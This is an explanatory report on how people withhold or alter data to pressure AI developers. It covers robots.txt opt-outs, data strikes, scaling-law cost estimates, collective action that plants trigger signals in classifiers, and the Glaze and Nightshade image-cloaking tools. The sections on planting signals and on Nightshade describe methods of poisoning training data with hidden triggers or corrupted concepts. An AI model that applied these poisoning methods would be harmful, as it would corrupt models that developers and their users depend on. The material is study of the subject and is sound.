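# Withholding data from AI developers: effects on model quality, model values and public bargaining power

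## What models learn from and how people can refuse it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, including news reports, forum answers, encyclopedia entries and computer code. Image generators learn similarly from pictures and their captions. AI developers collected most of this material from the public web without asking the people who made it, and since 2023 a growing number of those people have tried to refuse. Some post a machine-readable notice refusing collection on their websites. Others block the programs that collect the material, take their work down, or plant altered material for the programs to pick up.

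Refusal becomes a *data strike* when people withhold or delete data together to pressure a company. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, described data strikes as one form of *data leverage*, which they defined as "the power derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". A group exerts that power by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. Their examples, which predate ChatGPT, were mostly recommender systems and search engines, whose own users supply the ratings and clicks. Language models are harder to strike against in one respect, because much of their training text comes from people who were never the developer's customers and have no account to close. These people have to stop the developer from copying their work off the open web.

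### From a web page to a trained model

A web page can reach an AI model in at least two ways. One is through a developer's own crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Search engines have long used crawlers, and AI developers now run their own, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Another is through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a crawler called CCBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) explains that the archive dates back to 2008, contains petabytes of data and is deliberately left uncurated, though it holds only a fraction of the web. A site owner who blocks GPTBot but not CCBot may therefore still have pages collected for training through Common Crawl.

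Raw crawl data is full of menus, cookie notices and duplicates, so developers train on filtered versions, such as C4, RefineWeb and FineWeb, that remove these along with text in unwanted languages. The company Hugging Face publishes FineWeb, which contains English text. To make its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, the company had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality. The company then trained a second program, which needs much less computing power, to imitate the scores, and ran that program over hundreds of millions of snippets. Hugging Face kept text that scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. This filter might well keep a page on pruning but would probably remove a plant nursery's price list.

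Some filters also remove text that their designers judged undesirable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier work which found that such filters removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities, so a dataset can be unbalanced before anyone withholds data. This matters because so much training text comes from one source. Datasets derived from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and for Meta's first Llama model. Developers disclose far less about the training data for current models.

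The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make −log *p* a little smaller. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, styles of argument and facts, including facts about pears. By then, what it learned from the nursery's page is spread across the weights and mixed with everything else, so nobody can simply remove it.

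Datasets can also keep pages after the sites that published them bar the crawler that collected them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from pages that were off limits to its crawler by August 2025.

### Feedback, chats, retrieval and tests

People's data also enters at several later points. In post-training, annotators write sample answers and pick the better of two replies, users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred. Other models now do part of this judging, following instructions the developer wrote. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but that data strongly affects how a model behaves, such as when it hedges, what it declines to do and how it handles a question about abortion.

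Conversations with chatbots are another source, where the provider's terms and the user's settings allow training on them. These conversations can include material whose owner had refused to let models train on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe how this could happen, though they did not observe it. A site might block GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. The page's text then appears in the chat, and the model learns from it if the provider trains on chats without further filtering.

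That fetch is an example of retrieval, which means looking up pages when a user asks a question. The model uses the page to answer, but its weights don't change, so it learns nothing lasting from it. OpenAI uses a different bot for each function: GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User acts on a user's request. A site can block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot. Many sites have reason to do this, because a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a bare link.

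Developers also depend on people to evaluate their models. They use exam papers, test problems written by experts, and the votes of volunteers who compare two answers. Withholding a test question leaves models just as able but makes the developer less sure how good its model is, which may matter when it chooses which version to release.

### How robots.txt works

The most common instrument of refusal is a text file called robots.txt, which sits at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994 for the crawlers of that time, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. The following file blocks one crawler and leaves all the others free:

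```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
```

The first line names the crawler. The second bars it from every address that begins with a slash, which is every address on the site. The third line starts a new group for any crawler without a group of its own, and since no rule follows, those crawlers may fetch everything. The third line is unnecessary, because under the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, no rules apply to a crawler that has no matching group. If the owner added "Allow: /press/" under the second line, GPTBot could read that one folder, because the longer, more specific match takes precedence.

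A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. Koster and colleagues write that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise anyone who needs real protection to use passwords or something similar. They also warn that listing a path in the file reveals to everyone that it exists.

A second weakness is that to block only AI crawlers, the nursery's owner has to list each one by name. A new company's crawler is free to collect the site's pages until the owner hears of it. Most owners do not write such lists. In September 2025, 55.6% of the million most visited websites had a robots.txt file, and of the files that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected, 64.1% contained only blanket rules for all crawlers. Blanket rules work poorly here because a site that bars all crawlers also bars the search engines that bring it readers.

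Several schemes instead let owners refuse a particular use of their content. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* presents Google-Extended, a name that owners can list in robots.txt, as a control over the use of their content in training Google's models. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, offers a line in which owners can separately allow or refuse search, AI training and "AI input", its term for retrieval. The widest agreement so far came on 30 October 2026. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed that owners write `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would normally go. Owners could then use one group of rules to tell every participating company not to train on their site.

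Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support that day. None had said it was already reading the signal, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google plans to start early that year, and the other two gave no date. The older controls remain in force at OpenAI, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, cautions that the draft has no formal standing at the IETF, although adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it the standard in practice. Cooper's larger complaint is that the signal covers training but has no counterpart for search or other uses when a user asks a question, which is where the industry's attention has moved. Companies also interpret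 the signal differently. Rijo reports that at Google it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages.

### Four forms of refusal

Opting out means stating in machine-readable form that content is not for AI training. Website owners mainly do this through robots.txt, and chatbot users can do it for their conversations through a privacy setting in their account. On the web, an opt-out mostly affects future pretraining data. It affects retrieval only if the owner also names the retrieval agents, and even then it may fail. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Any opt-out works only on companies that choose to honour it.

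A website can block a crawler at the server by recognising it and sending it nothing, which does not depend on the operator's cooperation. For instance, the website can check for the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for each of its agents. This cuts off both pretraining and retrieval, at least for crawlers that identify themselves honestly, but does not affect copies on other sites.

Withdrawing or deleting work removes it from future crawls and from retrieval, and a person who stops using a chatbot stops supplying chats and ratings for post-training. Deleting work does not change models already trained on it. Vincent and colleagues therefore argue that the power of deletion depends on whether regulators can make companies retrain or destroy models. They cite one precedent from 2021, in which the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial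 recognition models it had trained on them.

Poisoning means supplying false or altered data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Poisoned data can enter at any stage that takes in outside material, such as user ratings or retrieved pages. Poisoning is also the only form of refusal in which a few people might have a large effect. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which tampering with less than 1% of a training set in one case, and 3% in another, meaningfully changed a classifier's performance. But poisoning takes skill and may break computer-fraud laws. Developers also look for poisoned data, and once they remove it, the effect is only that of a data strike.

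### Individuals, publishers and platforms

Using these methods requires control of the server. A newspaper or other publisher owns both its articles and its website, so it can edit robots.txt, block addresses, or offer a licence. Some publishers refuse access as a first step in negotiating. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other papers with licensing agreements allowed OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refused those of other companies.

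An illustrator who posts on a social network cannot edit the site's robots.txt file. In a position paper for an IETF workshop, OpenAI called the file "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and because other people quote and repost it. Individuals can instead delete their posts, change their account settings, leave the network, or alter their pictures before uploading them.

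A platform, such as a forum or a website host, can refuse on behalf of millions of people who never expressed a view, an arrangement known as delegated consent. It can also block crawlers and then sell the same posts to a developer under licence. The block looks like refusal from outside, but the users who wrote the posts may have had no say in either decision.

### Quality, values and power

Withholding data may achieve more by one measure than by another. The simplest measure is model quality, which is whether a model trained without the data answers less accurately or scores worse on tests.

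The next concerns alignment, which here means the values, opinions and behaviours a model shows, and whose they are. AI researchers often use the word more broadly, for getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. A chatbot asked about rent control may describe the economics accurately and still present one side's view as the sensible default, or decline to take a position. That tendency may come from the people who wrote the pretraining text, from the annotators, or from the employees who drafted the company's rules. If some kinds of people withhold their writing more than others, the mix of people behind the pretraining text changes.

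The opinions a model expresses can change without any loss of quality. If careful, politically neutral newspapers withdraw their text and partisan sites don't, the model's chemistry scores may stay the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in FineWeb, where the share of text rated as educational rose slightly while the share from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell. They measured datasets, so their findings don't show whether a model trained on the later data would express different opinions.

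Bargaining power, by contrast, concerns whether companies pay, ask permission, or change a policy. A model can get worse without its developer giving way, for example if competitors have lost the same data or if the strikers never made a demand that the company could meet. Small strikes have little effect on a company with an enormous dataset, because each extra piece of data tends to add less than the one before. Vincent and colleagues observe that the same few people might achieve more by giving their data to a small competitor, for which it would be a large gain. Conversely, a newspaper may win a contract even if losing its articles would not lower the model's test scores, because the developer wants today's articles for retrieval or wants to avoid a lawsuit.

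Gaining bargaining power can even conflict with influencing a model's values. Vincent and colleagues note that in recommender systems, a data strike nearly always hurts the strikers most, because the system gets worse at serving people like them. Something similar could happen with language models. A community that withdraws its writing in protest may get the developer to listen, but the model may then learn about the community mainly from outsiders.

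## 2019 to 2026: How many people a data strike needs

Researchers first tested data strikes on film recommendations. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated them using two public sets of ratings from MovieLens, a website that suggests films. The smaller set has 1 million ratings from 6,040 people, and the larger has 20 million ratings. In each simulation, the researchers deleted all the ratings from a group of users, retrained the recommender on the rest and checked how well it still predicted which films people liked. They tried 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users. On the smaller set, they ran each size 250 times, with a new random group each time.

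The simulated users protested in one of two ways. Strikers withdrew their ratings but kept using the site as guests, so they saw films in order of average rating instead of a personal list. Boycotters withdrew their ratings and left. To compare the two, the researchers counted "surfaced hits". For example, if a user had liked twelve of the films in the test data, the researchers counted how many of them were in the recommender's top twelve for that user. Users who had left the site scored zero.

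A boycott by 30% of users cut surfaced hits from 77.4% to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut them to 76.7%. Personalisation adds only 1.4 points on this measure compared with ranking films by average rating for everyone, so the strike removed half its benefit. A strike by 37.5% of users left the recommender no better than an algorithm from 1999. Small differences of this kind can be worth a lot of money, and the researchers cite an estimate of $1 billion in revenue for Netflix.

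They considered 30% a realistic turnout because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. Either is much easier than taking part in a data strike, and someone who once avoided a brand of coffee may not be willing to join a campaign against a service they use every day.

Strikes were also weaker on the larger dataset, where a 30% strike removed 37.0% of the benefit of personalisation, against 50.2% on the smaller one. Strikers bore most of that 37.0% loss, since by design they received no personal recommendations. Users who did not strike lost 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller set but only 4.2% on the larger, probably because many of the remaining users shared the strikers' tastes. The 4.2% figure is the better guide to language models, because a blogger who deletes a blog still gets the same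 answers from ChatGPT as everyone else. The strike can therefore work only through the loss of the text.

The researchers then had half of the people in a group strike and measured the effect on the other half. When half of all women struck, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and by 0.09% for men. When horror fans struck, the damage to other horror fans was about seven times the damage to everyone else. The ratio was nine for under-18s and close to one for men. Vincent, Hecht and Sen suggest that groups with unusual tastes are harder to replace, but the evidence is thin, since the correlation they found probably depended on a few outliers. A strike of this kind could send the affected users to a competitor. It also gives people a reason not to join, because it does the most harm to people like them.

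### Giving data to a competitor

Data can be copied, so people can also put pressure on a company by giving their data to a rival. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small competitor that had only the data protesters gave it. They compared how well the two companies predicted film ratings, made recommendations from Pinterest activity, classified images and classified text. Between 1% and 50% of users contributed, and in some runs they also deleted their data from the large company. The image and text datasets did not record who supplied each item, so for those the researchers drew random items instead of random people.

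When 20% of users contributed, the competitor got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on every task. In some conditions 5% of users got it halfway. Each extra piece of data adds less than the one before, which explains both this result and the weakness of strikes.

A better competitor may not change the original company's behaviour, because the competitor may lack capital and that company's users may find it hard to switch. Vincent and colleagues raise this problem in their 2021 framework, which treats contribution as a third form of data leverage alongside strikes and poisoning. The table below summarizes their assessment of the three.

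| | Cost of taking part | Legal and ethical risk | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate, since the service gets worse for strikers | Low, though deleting old data may require a privacy law | Little effect | Potentially huge effect |
| Data poisoning | High, since it takes time, skill and often coordination | High, since it involves deception and may be illegal | Potentially huge effect, unless the company detects it | Can make a dataset unusable |
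| Contribution to a competitor | Low, since people can keep using the old service | Moderate, since the data may expose other people | Large effect | Each extra person adds less |

Machine learning researchers and other technical workers are best placed to poison data, and they already have more influence than most people. Vincent and colleagues also think that strikes and poisoning aimed at shared resources would probably do more harm than good. Vandalising Wikipedia, for instance, would hurt its readers and every small company that relies on it, as well as the intended target. Improving Wikipedia has a drawback too, because the companies that can afford the most computing power gain the most from it.

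### What missing text costs a language model

A well-known formula gives a rough idea of what a strike would cost the developer of a language model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted this formula to the results:

```
L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
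```

*L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The last term is the extra loss due to limited data.

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The data term accounts for about 0.163 of its total loss of about 1.94. If a random 8% of the tokens disappeared, the data term would grow by a factor of 0.92^−0.28, or about 1.024, and the loss would rise by only about 0.004, which means the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token would fall by about 0.4%. Removing half the tokens would raise the loss by about 0.035. By the same formula, the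 developer could make up for losing 8% of the tokens with a model about 15% larger, and for losing half with one nearly five times as large.

The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the formula fitted it poorly. With their refitted data term of about 2085/D^0.366, a strike looks even weaker, raising the loss by about 0.002 for the random 8% and 0.022 for half.

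The original formula also implies that giving data to a small developer can affect model loss more than withholding the same data from a large one. Suppose a community has written 14 billion tokens, or 1% of Chinchilla's training data. Withdrawing them would raise Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0005. Giving them to a developer that has only 14 billion tokens of its own would lower that developer's loss by about 0.10, an effect more than 200 times as large. But the small developer gains only if it doesn't already have the text. Both developers can get most of the open web from Common Crawl, so contributing makes the most sense for private material such as chats.

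All these figures assume that the missing text is a random sample, but real refusals are not random. If the web held 100 million tokens about repairing church organs and organ builders took down 90% of them, Chinchilla's overall loss would rise by about 0.000003, which no one would notice. But if the loss on text about organs followed its own curve with the same exponent, the data term in that curve would nearly double, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9. Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit curves for single subjects, so this curve is an assumption, and a model could learn something about organs from text on pianos. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured losses from withheld text in real language models.

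### Steering a model with a few altered examples

A group that alters its data instead of withholding it may need far fewer people. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how few, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to each item, such as a skill to a résumé. Suppose some freelancers want a job platform's classifier to tag them as software developers. They add an unusual character to their résumés and, if the platform lets them, change their listed skill to software development. If the classifier learns to connect the character with that skill, anyone who adds the character later will get the tag.

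Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. They measure success, *S*, as the probability that a randomly chosen item gets the desired label once someone adds the signal to it. For a group that can change both the items and their labels, they proved this lower bound, given here as they revised it in 2024:

```
S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ
```

The terms are as follows:

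- α (alpha) is the group's share of the people in the training data.
- ξ (xi) is how common the signal already is, as a share of the data before the group changes anything. Strictly, it is an upper limit on that share.
- Δ (delta) is how strongly the original data favours some other label. For each possible item with the signal, take the probability of its most likely label and subtract the probability of the label the group wants. Δ is the largest such difference.
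- ε (epsilon) is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. At 0, it always picks the label that is most probable given the training data. Otherwise it picks the label that would be most probable if someone shifted up to ε of the probability between labels. The bound requires ε to be below 0.5.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when ε is 0, which reduces the middle fraction to Δ. For an item with the signal, the classifier picks the label that most often accompanies such items in the training data. The group's items make up a share α of that data, and all carry the desired label. Outsiders' items with the signal make up at most (1 − α)ξ, and among them another label's share exceeds the desired label's by at most Δ. Outsiders can therefore outweigh the group on at most a fraction (1 − α)ξΔ/α of the group's signalled items, which is the amount the formula subtracts from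 1.

For a group of 1%, (1 − α)/α is 99. The table shows the results for the group's worst case, Δ = 1, with ε still at 0. The last column is the formula solved for α.

| How common the signal already is (ξ) | Guaranteed success for a group of 1% | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.1% | 0.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10 | none | 50% |

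A group of 1% is therefore almost certain to succeed with an invented character, but has practically no guarantee with a phrase that one résumé in a hundred already contains. It could still succeed with the phrase, since the guarantee is only a lower bound and most signals are not the worst case. If Δ were 0.2, the phrase would guarantee about 80% success. A weaker classifier makes little difference to a group with a rare signal. Raising ε to 0.1 multiplies the subtracted amount by 1.25 in the worst case, which still leaves guaranteed success at 99.99%.

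Many people can change what they write but not how a company labels it. In that case, only members who already have the desired label add the signal, and the group needs to be larger. Let *p* be the lowest probability of the desired label for any kind of item. With a perfect classifier, the formula subtracts (1 − p)ξ/(pα). If *p* is 0.1, it subtracts 900ξ for a group of 1%, compared with at most 99ξ when the group can also change the labels.

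A group can instead try to erase a signal, so that the classifier ignores a particular feature. Video makers might not want a video's length to affect its ranking, or workers might want a platform to disregard a demographic trait. Members leave their items unchanged but change each label to the one that would be most likely if the length or trait were unknown. The less the feature originally helps predict the label, the smaller the group can be.

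To erase a signal, members have to know which labels are typical, and a single user rarely does. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) sets out ways for a group to estimate the typical labels by pooling its members' data. It also covers "unplanting", in which a group tries to stop the classifier from giving a particular label to items with a signal.

### Résumés and playlists

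Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The simulated group inserted a rare dash-like symbol after every 20 words. When the group could also change the skill labels, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, or less than 0.5% of the training data.

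When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. The model then reliably included the skill in its list but did not reliably rank it first. Longer training made the model easier to steer, as the theory predicts, so a company cannot prevent this just by training its model longer.

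Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) got a similar result with music. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, they simulated fans who each added the same song by a little-known artist to their playlists. The recommender suggests songs based on what is already in a playlist, so putting the song next to others that few people listed worked well because it had little competition there. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in that data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

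These groups needed a tiny fraction of the 30% in the film simulations, but they were attempting something much narrower. The freelancers gained control over how the classifier labeled résumés containing their symbol, without changing the rest of its behavior. A data strike is supposed to apply pressure by making the company's product worse, and they did not do that. They also did not necessarily earn anything, since a freelancer with the right tag still needs a client. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the theorem covers predictions, not outcomes such as money.

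Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that success also depends on how the company trains its model. A company that notices the symbol could delete it. Still, later experiments showed that a small number of poisoned documents can also affect language models.

### Mistakes, rival groups and free riders

The original theory assumes that all members follow their instructions exactly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. Some used the wrong character, and others put the right one in the wrong places. In some runs, these members also gave their résumés random labels. With a group of 0.5%, mistakes in both text and labels cut success from nearly 100% to below 60%, but a group of that size still did well when only the text contained mistakes. Using the wrong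 character did more harm than putting the right one in the wrong place.

Organisers may therefore do better with a small, careful group than a large, careless one. In one comparison, a group making up 0.25% of the dataset, in which 10% of members made mistakes, outperformed a group making up 0.5%, in which 40% did. The larger group had more members who made no mistakes (0.3% of the dataset against 0.225%), so those who did make mistakes must have undermined the group's effort, presumably by teaching the model to connect similar characters with random labels.

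Karan and colleagues extended the lower bound on a group's success to account for similar damage from a second group. They subtracted a further term, the product of three factors: the second group's size relative to the first, how often the second group's data contains the first group's signal, and how strongly that data favours a different label. If two groups of equal size use the same signal to get opposite labels, all three factors are 1 and neither group has any guarantee of success.

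An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers showed that rival groups can ruin each other's chances even with different symbols. Two campaigns against the same company might therefore have to agree on their signals as well as their demands. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) examines how the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) studies the same problem statistically.

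Recruiting people is a separate problem, because those who stay out may still benefit. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, each person who joins bears a cost *c*. Members receive the full benefit *S* of the group's success, and everyone else receives a fraction γ (gamma) of it. A self-interested person would join only if *S* is greater than *c*/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, *S* must already exceed 0.4. Past that point the group grows by itself, but someone has to pay or persuade the first members. A strike for better privacy rules would be especially hard to start, because outsiders would benefit nearly as much as members.

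### Rare expertise and evaluation data

Vincent returned to the question in 2026, during the QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI, in a blog post called *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*. He argues that general data strikes have become harder because training sets have grown. But companies now sell general-purpose models for use in more and more specialised fields, and in some of these only a handful of people know enough to supply good data or judge the results. Vincent writes that a reader might "legitimately be one of the ten people who is a true expert". Such experts could refuse to provide rare data or to help test the models.

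The estimate from the Chinchilla formula supports the first part of the argument. Removing half the text at random would raise the model's loss by only 0.035, and a campaign of individuals is unlikely to remove half the web. But the number of people is not quite the right measure, because under delegated consent a single web host or forum can withdraw the writing of millions of people.

The second part has less evidence. The film simulations showed that a narrow group can do most of its damage within its own field, and the organ builders' case follows the same logic. But those groups included hundreds of users, and none of these studies tested what happens when ten experts refuse to work with an AI developer. Vincent's numbers are explicitly made up to illustrate the point.

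Whether a strike by experts works depends largely on how many of them the developer needs. If ten people in the world can write a good test of organ-repair knowledge and the developer needs only one of them, nine can refuse without any effect. Ten people can coordinate more easily than ten million, but any one of them can break the strike, and the developer can afford to pay each one a lot. Getting that money would be a victory if the experts wanted better pay, but a defeat if they wanted the company to stop selling to the military.

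Evaluation data gives people a different kind of power, because a developer may have to convince its customers as well as itself that a model works. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals, for example, needs doctors to vouch for it. Experts have less power where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof in a formal language or code that must pass a set of tests.

Experts can't take back a test they have already published. But once most models score close to full marks, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers need a harder one. Vincent cites research on this problem, known as benchmark saturation, as evidence that evaluators can have outsized influence. Experts who missed one chance to bargain might therefore get another when this happens.

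Developers can also try to avoid depending on the public by licensing data or generating it with their own models. Vincent concedes this in the post, but argues that it only shifts leverage towards data that remains scarce. If so, the benefit goes to whoever controls that data, which may well be a publisher, a hospital or a data-labelling company. Someone who writes about popular films on a large forum would gain nothing, because thousands of other people write similar things.

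## 2022 to 2026: Artists and writers try to protect their work

In late 2022, artists filled ArtStation, a website where many professional illustrators show their work, with images protesting against AI. The site had been letting users post AI-generated pictures without labelling them. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) reports that the protest lasted several weeks, until ArtStation banned the images. The protest put pressure on the platform but didn't remove anyone's work from a training dataset. Artists who wanted to keep their work out of such datasets turned first to opt-out registries and then to software that alters a picture before they post it.

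### Opt-out registries

The musician Holly Herndon and her husband Mat Dryhurst founded the best-known registry, Spawning, in September 2022. On its website, Have I Been Trained?, artists could search LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned images, and mark their own pictures as off limits for AI training. Stability AI had used images from LAION-5B to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*, Spawning talked to Stability AI for months before announcing that the company would leave the marked pictures out when it trained the next version.

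The registry covered 80 million works by March 2023, but artists had entered only about 40,000 of them through the website, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came from large rights holders, such as the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and from platforms, including ArtStation. Some of these platforms let artists choose, while others excluded their images by default, as The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* explains. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many artists wanted to refuse, because it mostly reflects choices artists made through platforms and bulk decisions by companies.

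The newsletter AI as Normal Technology compared the 80 million opted-out images with the 2.3 billion images in Stable Diffusion's training data, a share of about 3.5%. It attributed the low share partly to the opt-out process, which required artists to upload their images one at a time, and partly to many artists not knowing that their work was being used to train models. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out at the time.

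Stability AI (2023) repeated its promise to the US House of Representatives in May 2023. In early 2024, Spawning, its partner in this, announced in *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* that Stability AI had removed the registered images from the training data for two new models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. Spawning did not say whether this changed the images either model could produce. Spawning's other named partner, Hugging Face, added Spawning's consent information to the datasets it hosts so that developers could filter them. Other opt-outs had less success. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found that developers and websites had not widely adopted any of the new signals they examined, including a "noai" tag from the art site DeviantArt.

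A developer that honours the registry can still train on a copy of a registered picture. LAION-5B is a table of web addresses and captions, and a developer downloads each picture from its address before training. Spawning's software checks the addresses then, so an artist can opt out years after the dataset was compiled. But as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* acknowledges, each opt-out applies to one address, and an artist has to register every other copy separately. If a fan has reposted a painting on a blog the artist has never seen, the developer can still download it from there.

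*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) lists this problem first among its objections. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) adds that artists would have to opt out for every AI system as well as every copy of their work. Opting out has not become simpler since 2023. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists at least ten ways for a publisher to refuse AI training, and they sometimes contradict each other.

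### How Glaze hides a style

A registry also doesn't stop people from copying an artist's style at home. They fine-tune a free image generator such as Stable Diffusion (train it a little further) on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues found that this took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model can then draw anything in that artist's style, and some people share such models online for free.

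Most illustrators find clients by showing their work online, so they can't easily protect it by not posting it. When the same researchers surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% expected to post less or take work down, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought it would significantly harm their careers. The researchers recruited through professional groups that were already worried about AI, so artists in general may have been less alarmed.

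In March 2023 the team released Glaze, a free program meant to let artists keep posting their work. It makes small changes to a picture so that a model learns the wrong thing from it, a technique called image cloaking. Before an image generator learns from a picture, a program called a feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, which record things like subject, colour and brushwork. The generator then learns which features go with which captions. Cloaking is possible because two pictures can look almost identical to a person and still have quite different features.

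Glaze first picks a style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for someone who draws clean-lined cartoons. It then makes a private copy of the picture in that style, with the same subject and layout. Finally, it searches for small changes to the original that bring its features close to those of the copy:

```
minimise  distance( F(x + d), F(y) )   with   visibility(d) < p
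```

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* is the restyled copy, *d* is the set of changes, *F* is the feature extractor and *p* limits how visible the changes can be. Because *x* and *y* show the same subject, their features differ almost entirely in style, so the changes affect the features that represent style. A model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures learns to associate the artist's name with a style like Van Gogh's, or with an incoherent mixture of that style and the artist's own.

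The team tested Glaze by fine-tuning models on the work of living and historical artists and asking professional artists whether the protection had succeeded. For the living artists, the professionals rated the imitations a failure 4.6% of the time when the pictures had no cloak and 94.3% of the time when Glaze had cloaked them. The figure was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the pictures were cloaked, which matters to artists who already have years of uncloaked work online. More than 92% of the artists surveyed were willing to post pictures with this level of cloaking. By June 2023, people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times.

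### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Glaze protects an artist from imitation but hardly affects the large models that companies train. Much of the same team built Nightshade to damage those models. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposed that artists and studios use the tool against developers who ignore opt-outs, to make taking pictures without permission riskier than paying for them.

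Their argument starts from the fact that even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of most subjects. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, and found that over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. Someone who wants to change what a model draws when asked for a dragon therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of dragons and closely related things.

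A crude way to make a model confuse dogs with cats is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs, but a developer can easily filter those out. A Nightshade picture looks like a dog to people and has an accurate caption, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. After training on enough such pictures, the model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade pictures also all push the model towards the same error, whereas ordinary photographs of dogs vary so much that each one has relatively little effect on the model.

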